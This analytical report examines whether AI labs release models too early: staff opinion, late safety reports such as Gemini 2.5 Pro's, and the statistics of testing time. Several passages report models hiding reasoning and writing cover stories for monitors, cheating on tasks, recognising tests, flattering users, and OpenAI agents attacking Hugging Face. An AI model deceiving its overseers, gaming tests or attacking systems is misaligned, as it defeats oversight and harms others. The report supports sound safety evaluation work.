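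Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million in 2024, when he left OpenAI with a similar complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and to the tendency of popular posts to attract still more readers. View counts are not evidence of whether a claim is true or how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July statement, so adding their posts to the signatures would count them twice.

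### Doubts about unreleased models

The July signatories and Coxon were concerned with the speed of the whole field. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

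The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating for rewards in training, and researchers can no longer count on catching this by reading the models' written reasoning. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, the companies are losing a safeguard that would probably have worked on the Hugging Face attackers.

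The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The headline's phrase "models too powerful to ever release" fits only some of these views.

Employees who knew what releasing these models would involve told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is the clearest statement from staff that commercial pressure might override a safety judgement about particular models, though the executives had not yet made their decision. Several people at AI companies felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

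OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is hard to reconcile with the fear that executives would simply choose profit, at least at Anthropic and for now.

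Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but even if all of them worked at the two companies, they would be about a quarter of one per cent of the staff, using the lower estimate for OpenAI. Some apparently did not work there, since Mills attributes part of the account to people outside the companies. The word "many" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, and Mills does not divide the sources into builders, safety staff and others. The article shows that there was a serious argument inside both companies, but not which side had more people.

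### Surveys of experts

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. The most relevant recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three.

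One of the 24 risks in the study was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

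The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as they were. If both made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate fell to 7%. That was one of the largest falls in the study, so the experts may think ordinary measures can do a lot to reduce the risk from racing. Saeri and colleagues warn that the fall may also reflect the high starting estimate, which had further to drop.

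These percentages are not comparable with Hubinger's. He was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone, whereas a catastrophe in the study could be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, for example from a cyberattack.

The panel probably worries more than AI experts in general do. Its members specialise in AI risks, and many put themselves forward. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Members came from universities, governments and civil society as well as industry, and most had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI or Anthropic prepares a release. The study therefore supports the view that racing is dangerous, but it does not show what the people who build the models think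 of it.

An older survey, conducted by AI Impacts in 2022, did ask researchers in machine learning, the field that produces language models. According to Nolan, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Fear of extinction therefore predates the present race and extends beyond a few companies. But a researcher can believe the risk is 5% and still want to go faster, perhaps because they expect AI to cure diseases or think that a slower country would lose a war.

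A useful poll of staff could be small. If a company drew 400 employees at random and all of them answered, the result would normally be within about five percentage points of the true figure. That would be better evidence of staff opinion than 1,324 signatures from people who chose to sign. The poll would need to record whether each person builds models, tests them for safety or does something else, and ask separately about the next release and the speed of the field. An outside organisation would have to run it, since few people would give their employer a frank answer about whether its product is safe.

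### Reasons to understate or exaggerate

Employees own shares that can lose value if a release is delayed. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of stock at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra, an investment research site. Shares kept until the November listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, would have roughly quadrupled in value, ignoring the effect of newly issued stock. Employees who hold shares may sincerely come to believe that the next release is safe.

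Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares, which employees get after six months. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise it, but he attacked it as well. His willingness to give up money shows that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

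Fear of losing one's job also discourages criticism. In 2024 it led current and former employees to publish the "right to warn" letter, which asked companies not to retaliate. At least two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Korbak and Balesni, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. OpenAI had endorsed the statement and gave a different reason for dismissing them, so the signatures are unlikely to have been the cause. The dismissals may still have discouraged colleagues from criticising a release.

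Signing in July carried much less risk, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Some employees may even have felt that they ought to sign. Yet almost a quarter of the first day's signatories, across all the companies, signed anonymously, although the statement was mild and their bosses largely supported it. They may value their privacy, but if some were afraid, employees with a harsher complaint about a specific model probably have more reason to stay silent.

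Other biases make the worry look greater than it is. People who are alarmed have more reason to sign a statement or call a reporter than people who think things are going reasonably well, and reporters have little reason to write about researchers who are fairly comfortable with their company's testing. An anonymous source can also exaggerate without damaging their reputation.

A company may also benefit when its staff call its models frighteningly powerful, since customers and investors want powerful models. It is fair to suspect a marketing motive when an employee talks only about power. That motive explains much less when Hubinger writes that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, or when OpenAI's agents attack another company, because neither is good advertising. There is also independent evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician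 used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether the companies can control such models, so they depend more on what staff are willing to tell them.

Hiring and resignations also affect how worried a lab's staff appear. Many people join Anthropic for its safety practices, so its higher share of signatories may reflect whom it recruits more than what they saw after joining. Each worried researcher who resigns slightly lowers the proportion of worried staff.

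## What counts as evidence that a release came too early?

A poll of staff can show only what they believe about a release. Checking whether they are right requires evidence of how the company prepared for the release and what happened afterwards. A release came too early if the company should have tested more or added safeguards first, given what it knew or could easily have found out. By this definition, whether a release hurt anyone does not determine whether it was premature.

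Evidence that a release came too early can concern the company's preparation, such as whether it finished its tests, or the outcome, such as an accident after release. Outsiders usually learn about the preparation only if the company publishes it, an employee talks or a court demands documents. They can see outcomes more easily, but outcomes are harder to interpret.

### Signs in the process

A company that releases a model before finishing a test it promised has broken its promise, but the model may still have been safe. The company may have replaced the test with a better one, or held back the feature that the test was for. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers worked from early March to late June 2024. Testing continued for more than a month after the model came out in May, but much of it concerned voice features that OpenAI had not yet released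 to the public. During testing, for instance, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a filter to block this. Outsiders can check for unfinished tests if the company publishes both its promises and the dates of its tests, or if the red-teamers are free to say what they had time to test.

A release date set before the test results are in proves little by itself, because any company needs a date to prepare servers and brief customers. What the company would have done after a bad result matters more, and OpenAI reportedly had an older, tested version of GPT-4o to fall back on. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI three months before GPT-4o launched, said he had repeatedly seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work because a product had to ship on time, according to the Sun Journal. Unlike most critics, he gave his name, but he must have been describing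 earlier work. Outsiders rarely see a launch calendar unless a court orders the company to produce it.

When executives override a reviewer, they reject the judgement of someone who examined the product, but the reviewer may have been wrong. Reviewers are also expected to object. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said of ethical AI work that "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". The executives may also have had the problem fixed before release. Google, for example, says it launched Bard with stronger guardrails.

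If executives are not known to have overridden safety reviewers, that is only weak evidence that a release did not come too early. Insurance Journal reports that, according to workers, Google's safety and ethics staff were told not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Reviewers who obey such an instruction raise no objections for executives to override. If an override does happen, outsiders will probably not hear of it unless a reviewer or an executive talks.

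A company may also change a model after testing it, so that the results describe a version that customers never use. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company tested a "near-final" checkpoint, and the exact scores of the version in use may differ. The difference is often trivial, and a late change may fix a fault that the testers found. Outsiders can check for such differences more easily than they can check most of the process, because anyone with access to the released model can repeat any tests the company has published.

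A company that releases a model above a capability threshold without the promised safeguard has broken its own safety rule. That is more serious than publishing a document late, though the company may have used a different safeguard that works just as well. Outside testers can check whether it does, if they get enough access to both the model and its safeguards.

They also need to check whether the threshold has changed. OpenAI's safety framework once covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people or convince them of falsehoods. GPT-4o scored higher in this category than in the other three, at borderline "medium". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, the same week it released o3. A later model could therefore be much more persuasive than GPT-4o without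 crossing any threshold.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A late or missing system card means outsiders could not examine the test results when the model came out, though the company may still have run the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model released in March 2025, is a well-documented example.

According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised safety reports on at least three occasions. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report, with safety evaluations and red-teaming results, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made a similar promise that October under a G7 code of conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in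 assessing its models' risks.

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced the new model as Google's "most intelligent", so the White House promise almost certainly applied to it. The dates below come mainly from TIME and from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against Google's conduct in this case.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
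|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model without publishing safety results |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Said that it had published no report because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Published a short model card, its name for a system card |
| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages, with results of specific tests |
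| Late June | Published a longer technical report |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's release. It had only a brief section on safety, and Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". In the expanded version, published 34 days after the release, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking.

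Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that an experimental release is a limited one, meant to collect feedback before the full launch. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them at the full launch. But Google had just offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and calling a dangerous model experimental does not make it less dangerous to them. Doshi's explanation would be a good one for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Google had also called Bard an experiment two years earlier.

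Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished its safety tests, in which case it released the model too early. Or it might have finished them but held back the results until the full launch, in which case only the publication was late. The dates of the individual tests would show which explanation is correct. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to publish these dates for each release and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

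Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release. The institute's findings therefore cannot have influenced the decision to launch. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

Even PauseAI argues that the late card broke only the "spirit" of Google's promise to assess risks before release, but that Google "explicitly violated" its promise to explain the role of governments by not saying who had tested the model. That distinction seems fair, since a company can assess a model on time and publish the results late. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that Feryal Clark, answering for the British government in July, said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements.

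Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool and almost three months for GPT-4o. xAI had published nothing on Grok 4 when TIME's article appeared, more than a month after the model's release. OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", though it advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o.

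Late reports are so common that a single one is weak evidence that a company rushed its tests. Publishing a report on time is also weak evidence of careful testing. OpenAI published o3's system card on the day of release, and testers still complained that they had been given only days to test the model.

Anyone can check when a model card came out, but they may need an archived copy. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives only the date of the latest update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 27 June 2025, although the first version appeared in April.

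### Signs in the outcome

When a company withdraws a model, it has usually concluded that the model is worse than the one before. Withdrawals are public, but they can reflect well on a company, because one that watches its new models closely and acts at the first sign of trouble will withdraw more of them than one that ignores complaints. Companies may also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost.

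An incident in which a model harms somebody, or nearly does, proves that a danger was real. It doesn't prove that the company could have known, and somebody else may have been at fault. Victims, police and courts can investigate incidents independently of the company. Hugging Face, for example, announced a hack of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

A fault is much stronger evidence that a release came too early if the company could have found it beforehand with a feasible test. Critics have to show that the test was feasible and that the company had a reason to run it at the time. The second condition matters most, because with hindsight one can design a test for almost any fault. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flattering, meets both conditions. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and a week after the launch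 OpenAI was already adding tests for it to the release process. Outsiders can often check whether a test would have found a fault by building the test and running it on the released model.

### Luck and hindsight

A reckless release can end well by luck, and a careful one can end badly. Suppose companies make 1,000 releases. They prepare 900 of them carefully, and each of those has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. They rush the other 100, which have a 10% chance each. On average:

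- the careful releases cause 18 incidents
- the rushed releases cause 10 incidents
- 90 of the 100 rushed releases cause none

In this example, a rushed release is five times as likely to cause an incident as a careful one, but almost two-thirds of incidents follow careful releases because there are more of them. Someone who learns that a release caused an incident should raise their estimate of the probability that the company rushed it from 10% to 36%. If they learn that nothing went wrong, they should lower it only slightly, to 9.3%.

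The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-4o's launch is very weak evidence that a week of testing was enough. If each launch carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, three in a row would still go well 73% of the time. After three successful launches with shortened tests, a company's executives may therefore believe that they have learned how to test faster when they have only been lucky.

Hindsight distorts judgement in the other direction. After an accident, it is easy to see which warning mattered, but the people on duty may have seen it among many that did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that, "with the benefit of hindsight", early signals could have led it to respond sooner to the July 2026 attack. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were moving through the company's network, and let the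 test continue. Their decision looks terrible now, but it would be more understandable if they had received dozens of similar alerts that month that came to nothing.

Warnings written before an accident, such as the two OpenAI employees' emails that Business Standard describes, are useful because hindsight cannot have shaped them. But employees of a large company write many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. A fair assessment would also count the warnings from those months that turned out to be wrong. An investigator with legal powers could do that. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack in August 2026, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

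### The cases compared

The table shows how these signs apply to the four releases of 2023 to 2025 and to the July 2026 tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. "Documented" means the company or another named source has publicly confirmed the sign, and "reported" means it rests on journalists' unnamed sources. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way, and "no" means the public record indicates that it did not happen. A dash means the sign does not apply, because OpenAI was testing models rather than releasing them.

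| Sign | Bard | GPT-4o launch | o3 | Flattering update | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised tests unfinished | Unknown | Unknown | Reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Date fixed before results | Unknown | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Reported |
| Objection or doubts overridden | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Reported |
| Released version differed from tested one | Unknown | Unknown | Documented for some tests | Unknown | – |
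| System card late or missing | Unknown | Documented | No | Documented | – |
| Threshold passed without safeguard | Unknown | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Withdrawal | No | No | No | Documented | – |
| Incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented |
| Fault that an earlier check could have found | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Documented |

The entries that place GPT-4o and o3 below the thresholds rest on OpenAI's own judgement, so they are only as reliable as its tests. GPT-4o's entry for incidents is "unknown" because courts have not yet decided whether the model contributed to the deaths in the lawsuits. The flattering update had no system card, but OpenAI publishes those only for big launches. OpenAI did admit that it said too little about the update in its release notes.

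The strongest case of a premature release is OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users. Testers had doubts, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days. A feasible test would probably have caught the fault. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company had no obvious reason to make itself look worse than the truth. The case is imperfect because the testers had only a vague feeling that something was off and may never have asked for a delay.

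The 2026 tests provide better evidence of harm, and outsiders have confirmed much of it. They show that OpenAI went ahead without adequate monitoring, which is a different failing from releasing a model too early.

The case against Bard is the next strongest. Employees reportedly found that it gave dangerous advice about landing planes and diving, and reviewers reportedly said that it could cause harm. The two accounts support each other, but it is unclear whether the public version still gave that advice after Google strengthened its guardrails. The case against o3 is weaker. OpenAI's reply did not settle the complaint about missing fine-tuning tests, but nobody has shown that those tests would have found anything.

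GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 is the weakest case, even though OpenAI planned the launch party before the tests. The critics did not name any test that was skipped or danger that was missed, and OpenAI had a fallback plan. But the account of that plan also comes from an unnamed source, so it is no better documented than the criticism.

Counting the "documented" entries in each column would be misleading, because it would penalise companies for admitting faults. OpenAI has published long accounts of the flattering update and the 2026 attack, while Google has published nothing comparable about Bard.

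### Safer than a rival, or safe enough?

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether a release was premature. Some apply a relative standard, which lets a company release a model if it is no worse than what people can already get, while others apply an absolute standard, which requires the model to be safe enough in itself, whatever rivals are selling.

OpenAI has used both absolute and relative standards. When it released GPT-4o, its rule was that it could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Kahn and Nolan report that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would also consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

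Bard may have met the relative standard but not the absolute one. Some Google employees believed it was safer than competing chatbots, and if they were right, people who switched to it from a rival became safer. But a chatbot that gives divers advice that could kill them is not safe enough, even if another chatbot does so more often.

The case for the relative standard is that holding back a model protects nobody if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument is strongest when the new model merely replaces an old one. Suppose that a rival's chatbot gives dangerous answers to 3% of questions about diving and Bard does so for 2%. If people move a million such questions from the rival to Bard, they receive 10,000 fewer dangerous answers. If Bard instead attracts a million questions that people would otherwise have asked a diving instructor, they receive up to 20,000 more.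 Google could attract many such people because its search engine already had a huge audience.

The relative standard also lets the least careful company set the limit for everyone, because once it releases a dangerous model, the others can point to it and release something equally dangerous. An absolute standard avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and at present the company that wants to sell the model usually decides. A strict absolute standard can also do harm by leaving people with a rival's worse product while a better one waits for approval.

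A release can also pass an absolute test and still be worse than the model it replaces. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o passed the company's usual safety checks, but it was worse than the version users already had, which OpenAI could easily have left in place.

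## How much risk does more testing time remove?

People who think a model was released too early usually say the company should have tested it for longer. How much an extra month would have helped depends on how rare the remaining faults are and how quickly testers find them. Even a model that passes every test over a long period can still fail many times after release.

### What a clean test proves

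Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and it behaves well in all of them. A model that fails in 0.03% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing all 10,000, because 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound at the same confidence level is about 3/*n*.

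If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. Doubling the number of tests only halves the bound, and testers would need 300 million clean conversations to lower it to one failure a day. Even one failure might matter if it gave someone a usable recipe for a nerve agent, though 30,000 wrong dates in history essays would hardly matter. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that so many people use these models that failures nobody saw during development are likely to turn up after release.

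The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Testers learn much less from 10,000 rewordings of one question than from 10,000 different questions. Above all, the bound assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does with customers, but models can often distinguish tests from real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They showed the model transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It recognised 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and mistook only 5% of real conversations for tests. GPT-5.2 also sometimes noticed tests while working, without being asked. In one group of alignment tests, it wrote in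 its reasoning that it was being tested in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 99% of them, only 100 of the 10,000 clean tests would show its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 3%. Running the same tests for another month would barely lower that bound.

Models that cheat on tests cause a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task, in hours of human work, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. More days of testing on the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR did not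 consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each question by estimating how likely the model is to give a bad answer. A model that refuses a question 1,000 times in a row may still have a small chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the question's "elicitation probability". They estimate it for every question in a test set, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions to a much larger set.

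In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many questions, the number of zeros halves from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. Testers could then expect dangerous answers after release without having seen any in testing.

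Jones and colleagues checked the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been wrong by a factor of thousands, though mostly about very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a company false confidence.

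The forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as testers asked before it, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of questions they had tested. A popular model receives billions of queries a day, which may be a million times the number tested.

Researchers have since tried several ways to improve such estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of harmful questions to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so many of the unseen questions probably resembled ones already measured. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) save effort by concentrating on half-written answers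 that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

Some accurate methods deliberately produce many failures during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, as they were when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It proposes instead to train agents so that testers can forecast their worst behaviour from a few tasks.

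All these methods estimate how common a failure is once somebody has defined it. They need computing power more than calendar time, and they do little to find kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's simulation method, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off before a reply and have the new model write that reply. Software then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the familiar ones. After release, the researchers run the same counts on real conversations with the new model to check their predictions.

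They tried this on four releases, with about 1.3 million conversations. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in how often models misbehaved, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7. Its estimates of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The replayed conversations also seemed realistic, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

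The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. But overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and had a real advantage only where behaviour had changed a lot.

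Longer testing is still unlikely to reveal very rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but even if one kind of misbehaviour had never appeared in those tasks, the 3/*n* bound would still allow a rate of one in every 18,000 tasks.

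### How quickly testers find faults

Much testing is exploratory, meaning people and software try things until something goes wrong. In the simplest model, testers have the same chance of finding a given fault each day. If finding it takes *m* days on average, the chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

| Average time to find the fault | Found in 7 days | Found in 28 days | Found in 180 days |
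|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 75% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% | 95% |
| 600 days | 1% | 5% | 26% |

Extending a test from one week to four helps a lot with a fault that takes about 60 days to find. It helps less with an easy fault, which testers will probably find in the first week, and hardly at all with a very obscure one. GPT-4's testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months, which suggests that faults of intermediate difficulty exist but doesn't show how common they are.

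A short test that finds nothing should therefore lower estimates of the risk only slightly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious 60-day fault. If testers find nothing, the chance is still 9% after a week, but just over 0.5% after six months.

Each additional week of testing also adds less than the one before. The first week of a search for the 60-day fault has an 11% chance of finding it, while the last week of the six months adds only 0.6 percentage points to the total chance. At some point, the benefit of another week is too small to justify it.

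### The best day to release

To find that point, let *p* be the probability that the model has a serious fault, *L* the harm the fault would do after release, and *c* the loss to society from each day's delay, including the benefits users go without. On day *t*, one more day of testing reduces the expected harm by (*pL*/*m*)·e^(−*t*/*m*) and causes a loss of *c*. Testing is worth continuing until the two are equal, on day *m*·ln(*pL*/(*mc*)). If *pL* is smaller than *mc*, the best choice is to release at once.

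For example, a model might have a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $12 billion of harm and take 60 days on average to find, while each day of delay costs society $1 million. The first day of testing reduces the expected harm by about $20 million, so it is well worth the delay. By day 180, another day reduces the expected harm by only about $1 million, which is no more than the delay costs, so it is better for society if the model is released.

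The company bears only a share *s* of the harm and loses *k* for each day of delay, so its best release date is *m*·ln(*s*·*pL*/(*mk*)). Its daily loss can be larger than society's because some of the sales it loses go to a rival, which is no loss to society as a whole. If the company would pay for a quarter of the harm and lose $2 million a day, it releases after 55 days instead of 180, and the chance that it misses the fault, if there is one, is 40% instead of 5%.

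The 125-day gap equals *m*·ln(*k*/(*sc*)), which contains neither *p* nor *L*, so a more dangerous model would delay both dates by the same number of days. The gap narrows if the company has to pay for more of the harm or if delay costs it less. If users gain far more from a model than they pay for it, delay may cost society more than it costs the company, and the company may wait too long.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *m*, *p* or *L* for a real model. The formula assumes that every fault found is fixed, and it leaves out how rivals react, which the models of an AI race are meant to capture. It also accounts for a disaster only through its average harm. Making the harm ten times worse delays the best release date by only 138 days, and people who think some harms are irreversible may reasonably want more caution than that.

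The example also omits the danger of waiting, which arises because the company may already be using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that thieves could also steal a stored model. If these dangers cost society another $1 million a day, the best release date moves from day 180 to day 138. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* applies similar reasoning to human extinction, where waiting makes sense only while safety improves faster than the risk from other causes adds up. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

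A company could instead test a model before its employees start using it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90. The wait might need to grow because more capable models can have faults that take longer to appear, for example when many agents work together or a model remembers earlier tasks. In the formula, this means *m* may be rising.

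### Does automation make up for shorter tests?

OpenAI defended its faster testing of o3 by arguing that automation lets testers find more each day. If so, automation lowers *m*, and a shorter test can also be safer. In the example, halving *m* to 30 days moves the best release date for society from day 180 to day 111 and cuts the chance of missing the fault from 5% to 2.5%.

However, a company can cut testing time by more than automation makes up for. To find as much in one week as testers once found in six months, it would have to work about 26 times faster. Software may easily achieve that for questions with known answers. The best evidence for unfamiliar faults is an automated audit by Williams and colleagues, which would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault, and they already knew about it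 when they ran the audit.

Automation also doesn't help when the necessary test hasn't been written. After testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a similar problem in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished security flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers could do some of this work before they receive a model, so better preparation might help more than extra testing time.

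### How much time testers get

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so ten days of access may allow much less than ten days of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed companies' giving access voluntarily, saying "you have to stay on their good side."

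Published figures show that testing windows are short, but not that they are steadily shrinking. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures available up to April 2026, which miclchen researched with an AI model and spot-checked. The table combines some of these figures with two later ones from METR, for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Outside tester | Testing window |
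|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

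Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the testers in the table, only METR had that long before release, when it tested GPT-5. For a fault that takes 60 days to find on average, extending testing from 10 business days to 20 raises the chance of finding it from 21% to 37%. Companies also test their own models, often for longer than outside testers do.

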